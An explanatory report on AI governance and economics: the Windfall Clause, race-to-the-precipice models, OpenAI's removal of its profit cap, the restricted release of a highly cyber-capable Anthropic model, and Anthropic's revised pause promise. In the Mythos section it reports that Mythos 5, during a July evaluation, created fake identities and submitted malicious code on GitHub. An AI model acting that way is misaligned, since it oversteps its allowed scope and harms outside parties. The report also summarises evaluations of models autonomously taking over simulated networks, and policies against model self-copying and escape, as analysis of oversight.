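A firm with a profit of $500 billion would owe 1% of the $380 billion above the first threshold, or $3.8 billion. A firm with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe $10.8 billion for the second bracket and $240 billion for the third, about 10% of its profit in all. The small payments in the second bracket are partly meant to get firms and recipients used to the arrangement before much money is involved.

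AI developers' profits are far below these levels. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $10 billion a year, a twelfth of the first threshold, and OpenAI was making a loss. At that quarter's pace, the two companies' combined revenue would be $108 billion a year, so they would owe nothing even if they had no costs.

O'Keefe and colleagues called such a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible". They found no firm in history whose profits would have reached the third bracket, and when they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second. Competition makes the third bracket harder to reach. If a developer kept only 2.2% of the value of its innovations, as Nordhaus estimated American companies do, those innovations would have to be worth about 45% of world output each year for its profit to reach 1% of that output.

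They also argued that firms may be willing to make the promise because it is unlikely to cost them anything. In their example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion today, so the 1% chance of owing them gives an expected cost of $649 million. The most generous corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million in comparable dollars. Gilead gave that in a single year, while the $649 million covers all future payments under the clause, so the comparison overstates the clause's relative cost.

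In return, a signatory might attract staff and customers and make governments less inclined to tax or seize its profits. The last motive has a precedent. The Belgian mining company Union Minière made huge profits selling uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the government of the Belgian Congo a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

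O'Keefe and colleagues thought American law would allow the promise, because courts should judge it by its expected cost at the time of signing. They compared it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him over $5.3 billion. The options were worth far less when Facebook granted them, and paying him $5.3 billion then would have been absurd for a company valued at $100 million earlier that year.

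The same reasoning means that firms have to sign the Windfall Clause early. Once a developer has a clear prospect of a windfall, the expected cost of signing is no longer small, and the company's directors have a duty to shareholders not to give the money away for too little in return.

### Competition and enforcement

A signatory may struggle to raise money if investors can buy shares in a competitor that has made no such promise. O'Keefe and colleagues took this objection seriously because the more public-spirited firm would then be more likely to lose. Their best answer was to pay recipients in shares or options instead of cash, so that the firm could sell new investors preferred shares with first claim on the windfall. This would help with fundraising but leave less for the recipients. They concluded that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives.

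Some ways of evading the clause are fairly easy to block. A firm could not hide profits in a subsidiary if the clause counted the whole group's profits. Selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed would not help either, because the clause would apply to the proceeds.

A contract is harder to enforce against one of the most powerful organisations in the world. A firm with a windfall could defeat lawsuits, find new loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested choosing courts with strong powers and giving the recipients part ownership of the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. They admitted that these measures could not completely prevent the problem.

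The profit cap and the Windfall Clause also left open who should control the AI. A developer that donated all the money the clause required could still use its AI to disable a rival's data centres.

### Whether the clause would make a race safer

Smaller prizes might also make developers more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety is the chance that the team's AI does not cause a disaster, but precautions slow the team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If it wins without a disaster, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0, so when *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

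If every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on the gap between the best team and the second best:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

The second team can overtake only by choosing a level of safety lower than the leader's by more than the lead. Suppose the lead is 0.1, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The second team overtakes, because winning with a safety of just under 0.3 is worth almost 0.3 to it, while losing is worth only 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, overtaking is worth slightly less than the 0.1 the second team gets by losing, so it has no reason to try. A leader with a lead of 0.1 therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.3, it could choose a safety of 0.6.

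Near rivals limit the leader's profits, but they also limit its freedom to take precautions. More teams raise the risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average risk is 23% with two teams and 45% with five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risks fall to zero and 20%. The AI industry is closer to the first case, since anyone can look up how competing models score, although companies can hide models they haven't released.

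Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a promise by every team to donate a share of the prize, which they call τ. The effect depends on how much the firms dislike where the money goes. Bova and colleagues measure this dislike, *d*, on the same scale as enmity: at 0, a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the enmity to:

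new enmity = enmity × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × *d*)

If everyone promises half the prize and *d* is 0.3, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the safety of a leader with a lead of 0.1 rises from 0.2 to 0.34. The prize is worth 15% less to the leader, but a disaster is less likely to destroy it, so the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.29. If everyone promised 85%, the leader would choose full safety and its expected payoff would be about 0.74.

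Bova and colleagues also asked when firms would agree to a clause. In the two-team race above, before anyone knows who is ahead, both teams would rather promise the whole prize than have no clause, as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4. With five teams the limit rises to about 0.67, because the race is more dangerous and the teams have more to gain from making it safe. Firms are usually still willing to stay in once they learn who is ahead. One exception is a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety even without the clause, since it would give up money and get nothing in return.

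These results depend on promises much larger than those in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule. Under that schedule, a firm that earned 2% of world output would donate about 10% of its profit, which would raise the leader's safety in the same example from 0.2 to just under 0.22. OpenAI and Anthropic currently compete below the first threshold, where the schedule would not affect their incentives.

The clause in this version takes effect only if every competitor signs. That protects a firm from being the only one bound, but it also lets any one firm cancel the arrangement by refusing. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner can divide the prize and give part of it away. A firm can share money this way, but if it mainly wants power, or its government does, donating profits may do little to slow the race.

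### Sharing after the wealth is concentrated

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that the clause acts too late, because a company earning more than 1% of world output would have enough influence to overturn or ignore its promise. They would rather give people a stake earlier, for example through shares in AI companies, pooled computing power, or AI tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them.

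They understate what the clause would raise when they write that a company with profits of 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits. Under the schedule, it would donate 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of its profits. At today's output, that is $2.2 trillion, or roughly $270 for each person on Earth. Their main objection still holds, because the company would keep more than four-fifths of its profits and all of its control.

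Huang and Manning also doubt that governments would let a company grow that large. The US government broke up the Bell System, a telephone monopoly whose revenue at its peak was about 0.4% of world output. The British Crown eventually took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. If governments would step in again, the clause might never take effect, but the danger it addresses would also be smaller. The clause is most useful when a firm is rich enough to owe a lot and governments are still strong enough to make it pay.

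### Why OpenAI removed the cap

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the cap and move to ordinary shares. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025).

Altman's reason for removing the cap assumes that OpenAI will have close rivals and that competition with them will limit its profits. On its own, this explains only why the cap might be unnecessary. If competition keeps profits ordinary, a cap on extraordinary profits costs investors nothing, and OpenAI could have left it in place.

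The company's other reason was its need for money. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that Microsoft's $1 billion was small compared with what the company thought it would need. By May 2025 Altman was putting the need at hundreds of billions of dollars and possibly trillions. OpenAI had argued in December 2024 that investors wanted to back it but needed conventional shares to invest on that scale. Altman also said that easier access to capital would help with mergers and acquisitions (Fortune, 2025).

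Investors who care about a cap must think they have some chance of reaching it. Suppose an investor thinks she has a 90% chance of just getting her money back and a 10% chance of getting 30 times her money. Her expected return is 3.9 times her investment. A cap of six times her investment lowers that to 1.5 times, even though she has only a 10% chance of reaching the cap.

Competition also makes it harder for a company with a profit cap to attract investors. If OpenAI had been the only serious AGI project, investors who wanted a share of AGI profits would have had to accept its terms. With several such projects, they can buy uncapped shares elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues had raised this problem about their own clause, and it makes Altman's reasoning stronger than it first appears.

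His two reasons are compatible if competition would probably prevent profits on the scale of the world economy but still allow returns of 10 or 50 times an investment. Some investors had probably already come close to their caps. Fortune put OpenAI's value at $300 billion in May 2025. A stake bought when the company was worth $3 billion would by then have been worth 100 times as much, if we ignore the shares OpenAI issued in between.

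But this is an argument for raising the cap, not for abolishing it. OpenAI could have let investors keep all the profit they might reasonably expect in a competitive market and given anything beyond that to the nonprofit. If Altman was right about competition, such a cap would have cost investors very little. It would still have made the company's shares unusual, though, and OpenAI had said that investors wanted more conventional ones.

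### What the nonprofit received instead

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. The Foundation held a 26% stake at that time, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors. The Foundation's own directors now include Paul Christiano, who argued in a 2018 essay that the first human-level AI would have close rivals.

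The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant pays more the higher the price is. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year and would take the company's value from $500 billion to about $5 trillion, if the number of shares stayed the same.

The nonprofit's exact loss can't be calculated, because OpenAI has published neither the caps nor the full terms of the warrant. But suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees collect $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually earned $500 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the caps, whereas its 26% stake would now bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI earned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion plus whatever the warrant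 added. In this example, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit at any total below about $1.35 trillion.

On these figures, the Foundation gains if Altman is right that there will be many great companies. It loses if he is wrong, perhaps because using AI to do AI research lets OpenAI pull far ahead, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, reaches a similar conclusion about the lost profits. The group called the final structure a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would reportedly have given the nonprofit about $30 billion and no control. But it considered the restructuring a loss for the public unless the stake and the warrant together were worth as much as the old claim, which it thought unlikely.

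The group also worried that the warrant would lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. This matters because the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI's description weakens the objection slightly, since the warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years and a rushed release would not bring the payment forward. Still, the Foundation's wealth now rises and falls with the company's share price, which was not the case when the nonprofit's main claim was to profits above the caps.

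The new structure has the advantage of making money available sooner. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, emphasised that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on making society more resilient to AI, although Not For Private Gain noted that the Foundation had not said when it would spend the money. Earlier funding partly answers Huang and Manning's objection about timing, but the Foundation still decides who benefits.

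### What has become of the windfall proposals

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, but researchers still discuss it as one option among several. *Democratising AI* (2023), for example, describes it as a middle way for sharing AI profits, because taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories earn monopoly windfalls.

The Foundation's warrant is the closest existing arrangement to the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested a version of the clause in which a firm would issue shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a set level. The warrant works in much the same way, but it covers only one company and one recipient, and its threshold is far lower. If investors valued OpenAI at 25 times its yearly profit, a value of $5 trillion would mean a profit of $200 billion, on which a signatory to the illustrative clause would owe $800 million.

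## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The profit cap and the Windfall Clause dealt with money a developer might one day earn. In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide who could use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that a data leak had revealed the model's existence. Anthropic announced the model on April 7. It considered models of this class too dangerous for general release and offered this one only to chosen organisations.

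### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). This claim is weak evidence because Anthropic sells the model. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had early access, and it had been running the same kinds of hacking tests on AI models since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

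Some of AISI's tests are single tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program and using it to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that on easier tasks Mythos did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6.

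The larger difference appeared in a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

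A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in skill. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't retry finishes all 32 steps in about 3% of its attempts. Raising its success rate on each step to just over 96% raises that to 30%. Real models can retry, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a model that looks ordinary on single tasks can be the first to complete a whole attack.

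The Last Ones is in some ways easier than a real network, because it has no defenders or defensive software and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

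### Who got access, and what it cost

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, but promised up to $100 million in free credits. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

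Anthropic said it restricted the release to give defenders a head start. A model that can find flaws for attackers to exploit can also find them for defenders to fix. The company said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

The credits were worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. It gave up more in sales by keeping its best model from everyone else, though nobody outside the company can calculate how much. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter even though it withheld the model for nine of the 13 weeks. Anthropic had more demand than computing power, so chips that weren't running Mythos Preview could serve customers of its other models. A developer with idle chips would have given up much more in sales by withholding its best model.

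Quartz reported that a small group of people used the model without authorisation on the day of the announcement. Anthropic investigated and said the breach had stayed within an outside vendor's systems.

### How much time the restriction bought

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In AISI's May report, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as Mythos Preview in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

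So among models that outsiders could test, Anthropic's was the only one with this ability for little more than two weeks. Defenders had a longer head start. AISI switches off safeguards for its tests, but the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that are supposed to stop customers from using it for attacks. The defenders' head start ends when attackers can get the same ability without effective safeguards.

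On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards against hacking and some biological questions. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government.

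Anthropic has kept this division since. It extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the latest restricted model is available to vetted security teams and life scientists. That model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

OpenAI also limited access to GPT-6 Astra in September, but it reserved only the model's strongest hacking functions for trusted testers and let ordinary customers use the rest. In April, Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview from ordinary customers while defenders prepared.

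In December AISI published results that show how much OpenAI was holding back. AISI had built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) lists 11 out of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

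Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer." But the result has large caveats. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems from the start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

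The head start that Anthropic gave defenders in April covered only the flaws that Mythos Preview could find. A company that had fixed all of them by September then had to worry about Astra. Defenders therefore need early access to each new generation, but a developer that gave it once may not be in the lead next time.

### Whether open-weight models have reached the April level

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor its users, ban them or take the model back, and anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. In July, AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. That estimate, counted from April 7, implies that open-weight models would match Mythos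 Preview between early August and early November. But AISI warned that it couldn't predict from this estimate whether open models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

In the latest published test on The Last Ones, Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell short of the April level. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model in July, and CAISI (2026) reports that it finished 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

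With so few attempts, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance. If two equally good models succeeded in four of 20 attempts between them, one model would have at least three of those successes 58% of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative. K3 averaged five fewer steps than Mythos Preview did in April, and about as many as Opus 4.6, which came out five months before K3.

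K3 also trailed the leading models on other tests. In one, it was given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for 20 of them on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable than earlier open-weight models on long attacks, but recorded no verified successes on its hardest set of tests.

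No newer open-weight model appears to have a published result on The Last Ones, so none has been shown to reach the April level. Moonshot and other developers have released stronger models since July, so one may well have reached it by December. AISI reportedly thinks that even abilities comparable to those it saw on Zero Energy may appear in open-weight models in 2027.

A low success rate also protects defenders less than it seems to. AISI put the cost of a full run on one of its simulated networks at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts costs $850 per success, and one that succeeds three times in ten costs about $280. Many criminals could afford either, though on a real network each failed attempt might alert someone.

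Attackers have been using weaker models. The NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. They have knocked some services offline and broken into some systems. None of the flaws they exploited was new, so they didn't need a model that could discover thousands of unknown ones.

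The head start is less useful to organisations that are slow to install updates, because when Project Glasswing's partners publish a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 built its attacks on Firefox this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

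### Marketing and power

Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to advertise its model. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, urged security teams to look past the marketing. Epoch AI reported that sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe.

AISI's results counter the suspicion that Anthropic had made up the model's cybersecurity ability. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) read them as support for the company's claims. The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 is good evidence that Anthropic had no unique technology. It is weaker evidence that a wide release of Mythos Preview would have been harmless, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards and a successful break-in can take months to be discovered.

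Anthropic could have been right about the danger and still have benefited from the publicity. It filed confidentially for its stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5, and a model too dangerous to sell would impress investors. Restricting the release could serve both safety and business, so we can't infer much about the company's motives from that decision.

Whatever the motive, the restriction also concentrated power, because a private company decided who could use the best available tool to search the world's software for flaws. Willison quoted an argument by Drew Breunig that makes this more worrying. AISI had found that models got further when it let them use more tokens. If that holds in general, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. An organisation without access to the best model then gets less for its money,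 and in April the organisations with access included some of the richest companies in the world.

The main reply is that those companies' software runs almost everywhere. If the Linux Foundation or Microsoft fixes a flaw, a small hospital in a country with no Glasswing member benefits as soon as it installs the update. But these updates don't fix old or specialised programs that only the hospital uses. Adding 150 organisations made access less concentrated, but Anthropic still chose them. A public body could choose members with more legitimacy, though it would need the expertise to judge applicants and would probably favour its own country.

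The original partners included Google, which builds competing models. Anthropic probably would not have given a rival early access if it had mainly wanted power over its rivals.

### Sell widely, sell to a few, or keep the model inside

A leading developer with close rivals can sell its model to everyone and earn what it can before they catch up. It can instead sell the model only to defenders, as Anthropic did in April, or use it only internally. The value of each choice changes when a rival catches up.

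Suppose a developer could make $600 million a month from a new model as its only seller, and $200 million a month once a rival began selling an equivalent two months later. Over six months, selling widely from the start would bring in $2 billion. Selling only to defenders, at $20 million a month, would bring in $120 million. Selling only to defenders for the first two months and then selling widely would bring in $840 million.

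In this example, each month of restriction costs $580 million before the rival arrives. Afterwards it costs $180 million, but the restriction may no longer work. The later cost could also be higher than this, because customers who get used to the rival's system might not come back.

The remaining benefit depends on how the rival sells its model. If the rival also restricts dangerous uses, defenders keep most of their head start. If it sells without safeguards or publishes the weights, attackers get the ability anyway, and the leader gives up revenue for very little benefit. The leader can then argue that selling widely does no additional harm. Each of its rivals can argue the same, so several companies may release early even though all of them would prefer to wait.

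Developers can avoid much of this conflict by selling two versions of a model. Most customers want a model for programming or office work, so a developer can limit the full version to a few thousand vetted people and still earn nearly as much from a public version that refuses to help with attacks. This is probably why Anthropic moved to this arrangement in June and OpenAI chose it for Astra. The arrangement depends on the safeguards working, though, and AISI's results on the simulated networks can't be used to judge whether they do, because AISI ran those tests with the safeguards off.

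Keeping a model inside the company gives up the most revenue, but the developer keeps some of the benefit after a rival catches up. If the model has sped up the developer's research for three months, the developer keeps what it learned. The rival then gets a similar speedup, so the lead may not grow. While the model stays internal, the developer also has to pay for its chips without income from its best product.

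There is good evidence that companies have models for some time before they sell them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and o3. Anthropic had Mythos Preview at least several weeks before its first partners did, and never sold it to the general public.

But none of these cases shows a company giving up sales mainly to pull ahead. OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 before its release, and Anthropic was already selling Mythos Preview to defenders. A company that kept a much better model entirely secret would leave little evidence, so the lack of public evidence doesn't rule this out. Companies that depend on investors and customers to pay for computing would find it hard to keep such a model secret for long.

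Keeping a model from customers also doesn't guarantee that it won't harm outsiders. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that during an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

### What customers and courts can prevent

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked what would make an AI company careful if it cared only about profit. Part of their answer was that customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, and that courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes. Regulation can strengthen both incentives.

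They argued that customers and courts may do little to restrain a company that suddenly leaps years ahead of the rest. Such a company might gain more by undermining competitors or seizing resources than by pleasing customers, so it would have less reason to care what customers think. A court can punish it only if the harm isn't catastrophic, the law has kept up with the technology, and someone can enforce the judgment.

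Askell and colleagues saw limits to what customers and courts can do, even when progress is gradual. They warned that continuous progress could still be too fast for the law. They also thought that customers would struggle to judge how safe a complex system is, and that much of the harm would fall on other people. Their example was a car with faulty brakes, which can injure pedestrians as well as its buyers.

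OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on AISI's test within weeks, so it was not a leap of several years. Customers and courts should therefore have had about as much influence over Anthropic as they ever have over a leading developer. But a programmer who pays for Claude loses nothing when another customer uses it to break into a hospital. The hospital is not a customer, so it can't take its business elsewhere. To win in court, it would have to find out which model the attackers used and show that the developer was legally responsible.

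Anthropic restricted the model anyway, and its customers may be part of the reason. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase would be obvious targets for attackers. Google and Amazon were also potential victims, and both owned part of Anthropic. The company therefore had a commercial reason to worry about some of the people its model could hurt, though much less reason to worry about the hospital. Askell and colleagues also stressed that the people in real companies care about more than profit, and treated pure profit-seeking as a worst case. The restricted release is consistent with either a commercial motive or a broader one.

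Close rivals give customers somewhere else to go, which makes the leader listen to them, but the leader also loses more by delaying a release. A developer that is far ahead can delay a release for a year without losing much, but it also has less to fear from customers if it doesn't.

The developer of an open-weight model has even less to fear from the people its model harms. It usually can't see who is running the model, and many of its users pay it nothing. Askell and colleagues thought that measures taken before release, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, might work better than customers and courts if one company leapt ahead. Hacking is a reason to want such measures in a gradual takeoff too, because so many of its victims have no dealings with the developer. The measures would have to cover open-weight developers in other countries as well as the leader, since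 any of them could end the defenders' head start by publishing a good enough model.

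## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its 2026 revision

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up. In February 2026, when several competitors were close to it in capability, the company made most of that promise depend on what those competitors do.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet a serious risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

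At each level, Anthropic had to have precautions against theft and escape in place before it trained further, and other precautions in place before release. If the company's ability to build models got ahead of its precautions, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy followed a framework that Paul Christiano was developing with the evaluation group now called METR.

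Anthropic also ruled out rating its own models as less dangerous on the grounds that other companies' models might be just as dangerous. It kept the basic promise for more than two years. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### When Anthropic would still delay

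Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic separated its own plans from the precautions it thought the whole industry should take, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide precautions on its own.

The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. These could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. For AI research, Anthropic's test was whether a model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Once Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, its commitment depends on its rivals:

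| Anthropic's rivals | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Some have one or soon will, and all of those have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| Some have one or soon will, and at least one of those lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

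If takeoff is slow, a leader is most likely to face the situation in the last row, since one careless company among several close rivals is enough to create it. Anthropic did not define "soon" or "significant lead". Models have recently stayed at the top of Epoch's index for a median of about seven weeks, so the first row may rarely apply.

Anthropic did make it harder to privately use its rivals as an excuse. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, it must publish that reasoning and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors.

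After readers asked about the gap, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The company wrote in its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover, but neither statement requires it to pause.

In July, Anthropic made the threshold for automated AI research harder to reach. A model would not cross it if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes. In August, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of research speed, so its promise to delay while in the lead has probably never taken effect.

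### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

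GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains another reason for the revision. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a dangerous level could force Anthropic to pause, so the company had an incentive not to announce it. This incentive mattered because the thresholds were vague. Two weeks before releasing version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

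Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that it was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post, discussing one of the earlier statements, thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay as containing an unspoken exception for when other developers don't delay. The 2023 text supports the commenter, since in it Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

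In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the promise. He still thought that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it made future coordination between companies and governments harder. This is a serious harm because the approach in the second row of the table works only if developers believe each other's safety claims.

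Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause. A company that falls a year behind may lose its best researchers and its influence, but one that falls two months behind still has customers and a model good enough to study. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause, with the pause limited to a short, fixed period.

### OpenAI's clauses about its rivals

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The typical trigger OpenAI gave was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

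OpenAI's promise is hard to apply when several companies are close together. Each might have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and each could say that it was not clearly behind. OpenAI would also have to accept that its rival was careful and shared its values. It has never announced that the condition applies to Anthropic, even though Anthropic has led on some important measures.

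The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was planning to revise its rules, so this clause may not last.

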